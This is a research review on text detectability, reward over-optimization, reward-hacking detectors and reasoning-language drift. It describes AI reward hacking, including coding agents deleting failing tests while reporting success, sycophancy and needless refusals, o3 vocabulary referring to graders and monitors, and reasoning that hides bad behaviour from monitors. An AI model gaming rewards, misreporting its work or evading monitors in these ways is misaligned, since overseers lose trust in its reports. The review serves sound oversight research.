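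The study is more persuasive about the effect of the kind of text requested. All 15 prompts ask for an essay or analysis, for example on the benefits and drawbacks of remote work, while the human collections contain text of every kind. Even a model that imitated human essays perfectly would differ from that average. Mahapatra calls this context shift and adds a second mechanism, in which a feature such as a numbered list, once begun, makes more of the same likely. This could explain why base models also departed so far from the human frequencies. The phrase "delve into" had its highest ratio, about 178, in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The study does not include human essays on the same 15 topics, which would show how much of the difference is due to genre.

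### Excluding unlikely words

A third explanation is the way software chooses words from a model's probabilities. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how many human word choices the usual cut-offs exclude, and also tested whether those cut-offs make text detectable. They generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 sampling settings. Their classifiers used only the text's mean log-likelihood under a separate model and the variety of its word sequences, and achieved an average AUROC of about 0.97.

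Detection was easier when a model always chose the most probable token (AUROC 0.988) than when it could choose among the top 15 (0.924). A classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, reached 0.949 on the newer models, almost the same as classifiers trained on those models' own output. Since GPT2-XL had no preference training, what the classifier learned from it cannot have come from raters.

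Limiting a model to its most likely tokens excludes content words (such as nouns and verbs) more often than function words (such as "the" and "of"). In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that a cut-off at the top 10 tokens would exclude 42.4% of the tokens in human writers' content words and 12.0% of those in their function words. A system with this cut-off can reproduce the grammar of human text more easily than its vocabulary.

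If the cut-offs cause detectability, then rules that exclude fewer human word choices should produce text that is harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with sampling rules that keep every token above a minimum probability, which leaves many tokens available when the model is uncertain. With Qwen2-7B, rules that excluded fewer human choices always had a lower AUROC, with a drop of up to 0.14 to 0.16 depending on the classifier. Results were mixed with GPT2-XL, where one rule reduced the share of excluded human choices from 9.2% to 6.1% but slightly raised the AUROC. Exclusion therefore seems to cause detectability in some models but to predict it poorly in others.

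Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, found even larger effects in a single base model, Llama-3.2-3B. They varied the temperature T, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising the temperature shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.94 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 1.1. An AUROC of 0.02 means that the detector still separated the texts almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed, because the machine texts had become more surprising than the human ones.

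The reversal has limited practical importance because much of the text generated at high temperatures is nonsense. At a temperature of 1.1, its mean perplexity was 612, compared with 14 for human text. Results at ordinary settings matter more. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, a common choice, Binoculars reached 0.97 on this base model. It had an advantage because it used the same model that had generated the text, but the result shows that text can be easy to detect even when the model has had no preference training. The reversal also depends on the type of detector. A classifier that Dubois and colleagues trained on text from all 37 of their settings was right at least 95% of the time on each of them, although its accuracy fell to an average of 72% when they replaced the human news articles with news from another source.

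Lowering the temperature is itself a form of optimization pressure. It acts on each token as the factor exp(r/β) does in preference training, if the reward r is the token's own log-probability:

p^(1/T) = p × exp(((1 − T)/T) × log p).

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 corresponds to a reward for predictability with β = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A detector that measures only predictability can't distinguish a low temperature from training that made the model more certain of its words. For this reason, results from commercial assistants can't show whether preference training makes text detectable. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were highly detectable, with AUROCs above 0.98, but they don't attribute this to preference training because they could not fully control the sampling.

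### Comparing base and tuned models on the same texts

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, come closest to a fair comparison. They had base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length, and used another language model to help remove broken output from the base models. This keeps genre and length roughly constant, which addresses the two weaknesses of Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following experiment.

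The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Anand and colleagues also searched a large index of pre-2023 text for exact matches to the continuations. In all five genres, the human continuations had the longest matches on average, followed by the base models' and then the tuned models'. This measure does not rely on a detector, though some of the human texts' longer matches may come from the index containing their sources.

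The base models received only the opening of the text, while the tuned models received it in a chat format with an instruction. To remove this difference, Anand and colleagues repeated the test on three pairs with identical plain prompts. Tuning still raised the detection rate, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The chat format explains part of the gap, but a large effect of training remains. For these detectors, the kind of text requested cannot be the main explanation, because both versions of each model continued the same passages.

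Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the tuned models more often. Anand and colleagues attribute this to its unreliability, since it also flagged more human texts than the stronger detectors did. Another possible explanation is that Fast-DetectGPT responds to unusually predictable wording, which sampling settings can produce in both base and tuned models. Pangram and GPTZero learned from labelled examples, and much of the machine text in those examples probably came from public assistants, so they may also have learned an assistant's style. If so, the evidence that detectors respond to decoding and the evidence that they respond to training would both be correct, but for different detectors.

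It is less clear that preference training is responsible. Anand and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, which had been through supervised training, preference training and sometimes other stages. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* made no errors on versions of OLMo-3-7B trained with Direct Preference Optimization, but its accuracy on the base model was already nearly perfect. If the 600 texts in the test were divided equally among the eight versions, the difference was two texts.

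Preference training can also make text harder to detect, depending on what it rewards. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), a short round of preference training on about 7,000 examples, aimed at a different writing style, reduced one strong trained detector's detection rate from 99% to below 20% at a 5% false positive rate, while the text remained grammatical and coherent. More preference training therefore doesn't always leave a more visible trace. The typical assistant style may be easy to recognize because many developers have rewarded similar things and detectors have been trained on many examples of the result.

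To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to change one factor at a time. They could start from a single base model and make one version with supervised training on human-written answers, then add preference training on comparisons by real raters. A further version would have the same amount of preference training towards a different style. All versions would continue the same human openings in several genres, with equal lengths and several sampling settings, including unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. The explanations predict different results:

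| Main cause of detectability | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Detection changes mainly at the preference stage, and its direction depends on the style rewarded |
| The kind of text requested | Base and tuned versions are equally detectable, and the difference from human text shrinks when people write in the same genre |
| Sampling rules | All versions become much harder to detect when nothing is excluded |

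If training has made a model more certain of its next word, its text will be more predictable than the base model's even at the same temperature. The researchers should therefore compare versions not only at the same sampling settings but also at temperatures that give them the same average next-token entropy. If the difference in detection then disappears, training acted mainly by making the wording more predictable, and changing the temperature could imitate or hide its effect. Any remaining difference would have to come from which words the model prefers, and a detector would need examples of the style, or a model of the raters' preferences, to find it.

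## Experiments on detecting reward hacking from outliers

Developers need to know when preference training has begun to make a model's answers worse. In reward over-optimization, the score that a reward model gives the answers keeps rising while their true quality falls. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what it was meant to measure. Over-optimization is harder to detect than optimization in general, because successful training also changes the text, including its style.

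### How quality falls while the score rises

Measuring over-optimization directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

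Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n selection,

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a sets the size of the early gains and b sets how quickly they erode. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n selection would reach its highest gold score at 6.25 nats and lose the whole gain by 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits Direct Preference Optimization, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

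KL divergence is a poor way to detect over-optimization, although it measures distance well within one training method. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than selection did for a similar gain. It also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose a model used to agree with a user's false claim in 10% of its answers and now always does. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. A harmless change in word choice that adds 0.02 nats per token adds 8 nats over 400 tokens.

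A developer can still use the divergence to decide when to stop. In a simplified model of training, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the true gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range by at most 2.3 nats.

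Random error in the proxy would not explain why quality falls. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal spread, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause. One likely cause is that optimization moves answers into regions where the reward model had few training examples and its errors are systematic, in which case hacked answers should be outliers.

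### What over-optimized answers look like

Some signs of reward hacking are visible to any reader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists answers that grow longer during training, restate their points, add elaborate formatting and agree with users who are wrong. Models that write out their reasoning may also repeat thoughts and make useless self-corrections. Another sign is excessive caution, such as refusing a harmless request.

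One over-optimized model was asked the same question about cactus soil as Xu and Zubiaga's models. It gave sensible advice on drainage, nutrients and acidity, wished the reader good luck, and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors and prune it. Such padding is easy to measure, but correcting for it doesn't necessarily stop over-optimization. When the 2024 study of direct preference methods added a length correction to the training objective, over-optimization continued and may have become worse.

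### Measuring outliers inside a reward model

The cactus answer comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, in which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's internal states to look for hacked answers. Their model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck that condenses each answer into a latent representation, a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and it calculates the reward from that list alone. InfoRM is trained to predict raters' choices, with a penalty for the amount of information the list contains about the answer, so details that don't help predict those choices should drop out.

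The reference distribution consists of answers from the language model after supervised training but before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these answers' latent representations. For a new answer with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to the spread of the reference answers and allows for correlations between the numbers. If the reference answers follow a multivariate bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. The p-value is then the probability that a reference answer would lie at least as far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer as hacked if p is below 0.01.

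In two dimensions, p is simply exp(−D²/2), so a squared distance of 12 gives exp(−6), or about 0.0025, and the answer is flagged. Suppose both dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Two answers could then compare as follows:

| Position of the answer | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 12 | 0.0025 | Yes |
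| (3, 1.5) | 3.35 | 9 | 0.011 | No |

The second answer is further from the mean in straight-line distance, but it is less unusual because the two numbers tend to rise together. With 128 dimensions, squared distances average 128 even for reference answers, and the threshold is about 168.

Miao and colleagues measure the severity of reward hacking by the share of answers flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability. It should be about 1% if training has changed nothing. They tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled which answers were hacked. For every combination of model and dataset, the hacked answers lay far from the reference answers, while the other answers from the same trained model stayed close to them. During training against an ordinary reward model,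 the share of outliers was low at first and then rose sharply. Using this rise to decide when to stop training gave better answers, as judged by GPT-4, than a standard KL penalty.

Training with InfoRM also produced better answers than training with an ordinary reward model. When GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama2-7B, one trained each way, the InfoRM version won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% on helpfulness prompts. On prompts about harmful requests, it won 63.6% and lost 7.6%.

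### What an outlier is evidence of

An outlier may simply be a better answer, since preference training is supposed to move answers away from the supervised model's. If training moved every answer by two standard deviations in a direction that raters prefer, the test would flag about 20% of the improved answers in two dimensions. It would flag only about 2% in 128 dimensions, because random variation in the other dimensions makes the shift harder to detect. A sharp rise in the outlier share therefore indicates a large change in InfoRM's latent space, but further evidence is needed to show that the change is harmful.

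GPT-4's labels cover only crude failures. Its instructions defined a hacked answer as one that severely repeats itself, refuses a harmless question out of excessive caution, or strays far from the question. A fluent answer that is persuasive but false meets none of these criteria, so it would count as normal. The experiments show that the outlier test agrees with GPT-4 about failures GPT-4 can recognize from the text, but not that the test finds subtler hacking. The evidence consists of plots of the separation between hacked and normal answers, which don't give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

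The p-values are less exact than they look. Miao and colleagues filter out the reference answers furthest from the centre so that the rest fit a bell curve. The test may then flag ordinary answers like the ones they removed, so the real false positive rate could exceed 1%. They also transform the latent representations in a way that makes hacked answers stand out more. The threshold is best understood as a convenient cut-off for comparing stages of training.

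The test also depends on using InfoRM as the reward model. In the internal states of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Simpler distance measures didn't work even with InfoRM. Hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all of them. The test requires access to InfoRM and a clean set of reference answers, so someone with only the published text can't run it.

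Using the distance as a training penalty weakens it as a detector. When Miao and colleagues did this, the outlier share stayed low, but that is nearly inevitable when training directly reduces the distance. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence that the penalty helped. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred answers from Llama2-7B trained with the penalty to answers from the model trained without it by 39.2% to 16.3%. The difference was small on prompts about helpfulness, at 28.2% to 24.2%.

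Other methods examine the reward model more directly. Wang and colleagues describe Adversarial Reward Auditing, in which a second network learns from the reward model's internal states to distinguish genuine preference from exploitation. They also describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which alter the formatting of some answers and damage the meaning of others, then compare how much the reward changes. If the reward changes more with formatting than with meaning, the reward model has a weakness that training can exploit. This test doesn't depend on how rare an answer is, so it doesn't flag good answers for being unusual.

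### A negative result from image generation

Statistics of the reward scores would be simpler to monitor than latent representations. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a text-to-image model trained on four reward models at once. Human experts saw reward hacking begin at step 200 and attributed it to HPS, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The table shows statistics for HPS and for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, based on 50 images per step from a single prompt. The KL divergence is between each reward's scores and a reference distribution.

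| Training step | Mean HPS score | Mean CLIP score | KL divergence, HPS | KL divergence, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 0.253 | 0.267 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 0.192 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 19.6 | 18.1 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that "no reliable heuristic pattern emerges". The mean scores drifted downwards without a break at step 200, so they did not show when the hacking began. The HPS score fell even though the experts blamed HPS for the hacking, so a monitor that flags unusually high scores would have missed the problem. Standard deviations were no more informative. The KL divergence did jump at step 200, but it jumped for all four rewards, so it did not indicate the cause. By step 300 it was back below its value at step 100 for both rewards in the table, although the hacking had not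 stopped.

Scores also varied greatly between prompts. At step 300, the mean CLIP score was 0.14 for one prompt and 0.30 for another, a gap wider than the whole decline in the table. This problem also applies to text, where the normal reward depends on the prompt too. The rest of the result applies less well to text, because it comes from a few prompts with 50 images each and concerns summary statistics of scores, whereas Miao and colleagues measure the position of each answer in a latent space. Padding and repetition in text are also easier to count than visual faults such as oversaturated colours.

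Ba and colleagues had more success with a check that examines the images themselves. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of the typical faults each reward model produces, and its verdicts agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. Reward models left out of training can also help. When the researchers optimized for CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while the scores from two predictors of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. The same comparison should work for text if the reward models don't share weaknesses.

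### When the wording is normal

Text statistics can catch reward hacking that works through wording, such as padding, repetition, needless refusals or a stock phrase that earns approval. They are most useful to a developer who has kept outputs from several stages of training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that receives only the prompts, outputs, scoring rubric and visible scores. It compares early and late outputs, proposes shortcuts the model may have learned, measures how often each appears, and narrows down the training step at which each began. It raises no alarm if checking confirms none of the proposed shortcuts.

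Text statistics alone cannot detect a false claim written in ordinary prose or a hack carried out through actions. A coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs) can make a test suite pass by fixing the bug or by deleting the failing test. Its final message, such as "All tests now pass", may be identical in both cases, and if it is, no statistic of that message can distinguish them.

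The record of the agent's actions may not be enough either. In a *BenchShield* (2026) experiment, a language model received the task, the agent's full record and the result, and judged whether the agent had hacked the reward. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, missing 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The record shows what the agent tried, but a judge also needs the grader's code to know which actions could affect the score, and the grading record to know whether they did.

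*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting hacks when they saw them alongside a larger number of harmless runs. The models still had much more trouble finding hacks that they could recognize only by understanding the code's purpose than hacks visible in its form.

The strongest result in coding comes from a monitor with access to the agent's internal states. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, annotated 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B and counted an attempted shortcut as hacking even if it failed. Their monitor combines the model's internal states while it writes code with features of the final files. Its AUROC averaged 0.997 when it compared runs on the same problem, so it could not succeed merely by recognizing problems where cheating is common. This is much better than the *BenchShield*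 result, but the tasks differ. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on labelled runs to detect attempted shortcuts, whereas the *BenchShield* judge had no internal states to examine. All the *HACKTRACE* runs also come from one fairly small model, so the monitor may need new labelled examples for each agent it watches.

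## Experiments on reasoning text trained only for correct answers

Outcome-only training puts no direct pressure on the wording of a model's reasoning, because wordings that lead to the correct answer equally often earn the same reward. If x is the problem, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, the expected reward is the probability that the model π reaches y by any route:

π(y | x) = sum over all z of π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

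The wording can still change by accident. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason. The training program drew 16 responses to each question and scored them for correct answers and for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags. It then subtracted the group's mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation. If four of 16 well-formatted responses are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in a high-scoring response more likely, including tokens that had no effect on the answer. Over many groups, an irrelevant word's accidental gains and losses tend to cancel out, but when they don't, the reward does not reverse the change.

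In theory, training with a KL penalty leaves the relative frequencies of different correct responses unchanged, but only if the reference model stays fixed. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so after the first 400 of 10,400 steps, the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. The penalty was also weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats over a whole response lowered the training objective by no more than one extra wrong answer in ten would.

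### Mixed languages and strange vocabulary

R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The longer report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives counts of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The counts rose five- to sevenfold, although longer responses may explain part of the rise. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000.

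For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the reward kept the language consistent, whereas consistency steadily declined without it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. The evidence that suppressing language mixing reduces performance is therefore weak. The reward measures only which language the words belong to, so incoherent text in the target language would receive the full reward.

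DeepSeek did not measure how far the language had drifted. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied the same kind of training in several languages and found that the reasoning reverted to the language that dominated the model's original training data. Accuracy in less common languages fell severely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (RLVR is another name for outcome-only training), point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing is not necessarily a departure from human language.

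Passages that no human would write are stronger evidence of drift. In 2025 Arun Jose reported that leading reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing these passages considerably lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models were using them. Some of the drop could also have come from the removal itself, because it left the model with text unlike what it normally produces.

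Part of Jose's evidence has since weakened. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 with the same code but a copy of the model hosted by another company. Each test used three responses to each of 100 difficult science questions, and GPT-4o graded their illegibility. The mean grade fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Originally, 20% of responses were graded 7 or higher, but none in the new test was graded above 5. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. The most likely explanation is that the first company was running the model badly, so the gibberish came from a technical fault and not from training.

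Jose called the new results convincing but thinks the findings on the usefulness of illegible passages may still hold. An illegible passage can help a model even if a legible one would have helped more. Jose had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness across 100 responses to each of 100 questions.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in general web text. A participant in a discussion of the essay *the unintelligibility is ours* cites their finding that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. The model also used "disclaim" and "illusions" unusually often, sometimes repeating them several times in a row. A faulty outside host cannot explain this vocabulary, because OpenAI ran the model itself. The odd words were more common in answers to science questions than in tests of whether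 the model would deceive people, which counts against the idea that their main purpose was concealment.

Outcome-only training may not have caused the repetition. A researcher who studied o3 says in the same discussion that versions from before its safety training lacked the extreme repetition. The researcher thinks the safety training, which included supervised training on the reasoning text itself, was largely responsible.

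Some words shifted in meaning in the earlier versions, which is harder to detect than a change in frequency. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through o3's training for capability. The words became more frequent and increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model from outside the task. Counting words exposed "disclaim" and "illusions", but the researchers needed extensive manual review to find these shifts in meaning. Measuring perplexity would probably miss them too, because an ordinary word in a grammatical sentence is not very surprising.

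GPT-5 produced some of the least readable text on record. Sullivan and Koller reprint an extract from an evaluation by METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. It contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, followed by the clear "Now final code steps". METR found similar language in the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though possibly less often, but it had only 81 transcripts and drew no confident conclusion. In one transcript, the model considers skipping a check on some programs and writes that a few may be invalid because of "code illusions". The phrase is odd, but its meaning is fairly clear from the context.

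Not all later models have moved towards plain English. The discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* cites measurements by the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence and were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

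### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate P, but the definition makes it possible to prove theorems about drift.

The KL divergence here is an average over human texts, not over the model's texts, so it is large when the model rarely produces things that people often write. A model can therefore have high drift even if all its text is legible. Suppose people solve a problem by two methods equally often, and a model words both methods as people do but uses the first 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 2.8 nats. If it uses the second method only once in a million times, the drift is 6.2 nats, although every text it writes is ordinary human reasoning. Drift can also be low when much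 of the text is illegible. A model that writes like a human half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller represent outcome-only training as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. They prove that such a sequence can reach any level of drift. The proof uses an imaginary model π* that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing it with the starting model π₀ gives the sequence

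πₙ = π₀ × 1/(n + 1) + π* × n/(n + 1).

The reward never falls as n grows, because no model can have a higher reward than π*. Every text that π* never produces becomes n + 1 times less likely, so the drift grows without limit, roughly as log(n + 1). By n = 999, the drift has risen by about 6.9 nats.

This theorem shows that outcome-only training permits drift, but not that it causes drift, because a sequence of models whose wording never changes also meets the definition. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite other work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The proof also doesn't require the reasoning to be strange. If π* always wrote the same clear English solution to a problem, the drift would still be infinite, because π* would never produce any of the other solutions humans write.

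They prove that drift has a finite upper limit in supervised training. The training examples include the reasoning, and they assume that every text people might write has some chance of being an example. A model that made human texts vanishingly rare would therefore fit the examples worse and worse, which the definition of supervised training rules out.

The limit can be too high to be useful in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training examples. If each token of a 200-token text is 10% more probable in human writing, the ratio is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and the limit is at least roughly that many nats. Sullivan and Koller also note that a particular supervised run may drift further than an outcome-only run on the same task. Their theorems compare only the maximum possible drift.

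The most worrying theorem is that any cap on drift also keeps the expected reward below its maximum. The highest reward requires a model that gives only the answer most likely to be correct. Because people sometimes give other answers, a model that never does has infinite drift. Any model under the cap can therefore increase its expected reward by moving slightly closer to that model, but the best model under the cap can do so only by exceeding the cap.

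The theorem does not show how much a cap would reduce reward. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model could write exactly as they do, except that only one in a million of its solutions is wrong. Its drift would be 1.06 nats for the whole response, so a cap just above that level would barely reduce accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the reasoning, but they argue that this would still be drift. On a problem most people can't solve, unchanged reasoning would usually be wrong, and if correct answers followed it, the words could no longer have their usual meaning. But a model could also learn to produce the correct reasoning that people rarely find. If people succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the model fails once in 1,000, with both giving the same correct solutions in the same words, the model's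 drift is 6.9 nats. By this definition, being right more often than people counts as language drift. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested whether readable reasoning limits performance in practice.

### Familiar and novel tasks

Their experiments test whether drift is instead a side effect of learning something new. A model can earn more reward on a familiar task by using abilities it already has, with little change to its wording, but a novel task requires new behaviour, which may bring new wording.

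Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They trained each model both by supervised training on the solutions and by outcome-only training, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs. The supervised versions of Llama and Gemma were more accurate than the outcome-only versions, but the reverse was true for Qwen. The researchers therefore also compared versions with similar accuracy, taken from different points in training.

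The researchers could not measure drift directly, so they measured legibility, using a design based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). Three small instruction-tuned models acted as readers. Each saw the first 0% to 90% of a reasoning text, in steps of 10%, without the problem, and guessed the author model's final answer. A guess counted as successful if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same type of training.

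After answering, the base models went on to invent and answer further problems, so the table gives separate figures for the first and last answers. The legibility columns compare versions with similar accuracy and give the area between the two legibility curves. A negative number means the outcome-only text was harder to follow.

| Model | Base accuracy, first answer | Base accuracy, last answer | Accuracy after outcome-only training | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility difference, outside readers | Legibility difference, sibling runs |
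|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The training program graded only the last answer, so about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement could come from learning to stop after its first answer. The task was therefore largely familiar to Qwen, while Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. Outcome-only training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only three models and one dataset, and Qwen, the only model familiar with the task, was also by far the most accurate. A better test would train the same model on several tasks of varying familiarity.

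The legibility test may also favour supervised training. The supervised models learned to imitate the GSM8K solutions, and the reader models may have been trained on text in a similar style. Outcome-only text could be harder for them only because its style is less familiar, and people might find it just as clear as the supervised text. Sullivan and Koller used three readers from different developers to reduce the influence of any one model's biases, but the readers could still share a bias towards textbook solutions.

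Results from sibling runs suggest that each outcome-only run of Llama and Gemma developed its own way of writing. Sullivan and Koller conclude that even a model with the same training may be unable to monitor another's reasoning reliably. The comparison with supervised training exaggerates the difference, though, because all five supervised runs imitate the same solutions and so should be able to follow each other's reasoning. More direct evidence would be a run that could follow its own partial reasoning much better than its siblings could.

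The drift in these small models is mild. One problem asks for the price of dog grooming that costs $100 before a 30% discount. The outcome-only Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly answered $70. In another problem, it calculated "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. An outcome-only reward can't penalize either mistake. Both passages are easy to read and contain nothing like "Ear illusions".

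### What odd reasoning text is evidence of

Strange wording may help the model reach its answer, be a harmless by-product of training, or encode something that the model's developers can't read. Counting unusual words doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Anwar and colleagues point out that both false positives and false negatives are possible, because harmless accidents of training can produce odd text and encoded text can look normal.

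Experiments that change the text are more informative. Sullivan and Koller replaced each reasoning text with one of similar length from another problem, and the probability of the original answer fell in every run, by 0.69 in one outcome-only Llama run. The answers therefore depended partly on the content of the reasoning, but this doesn't show that they depended on its unusual features. A researcher could test that by replacing only the strange phrases with plain equivalents and checking whether accuracy changes.

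The repetition in o3 looks more like a by-product than a private language. One participant in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* asks why an efficient private language would repeat the same word several times in a row. Another mentions a model that wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before it stopped repeating. Ruling out an encoding is harder, because it requires testing whether the text conveys more to one reader than to another.

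### Pressure on the reasoning itself

Developers can also reward or penalize the reasoning text directly, for example by training a model against a monitor that reads it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* cites a 2025 finding by OpenAI that this can produce reasoning that still contains the bad behaviour, which the monitor no longer detects. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning.

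That precaution doesn't fully work, because a reward that depends only on the output can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem.

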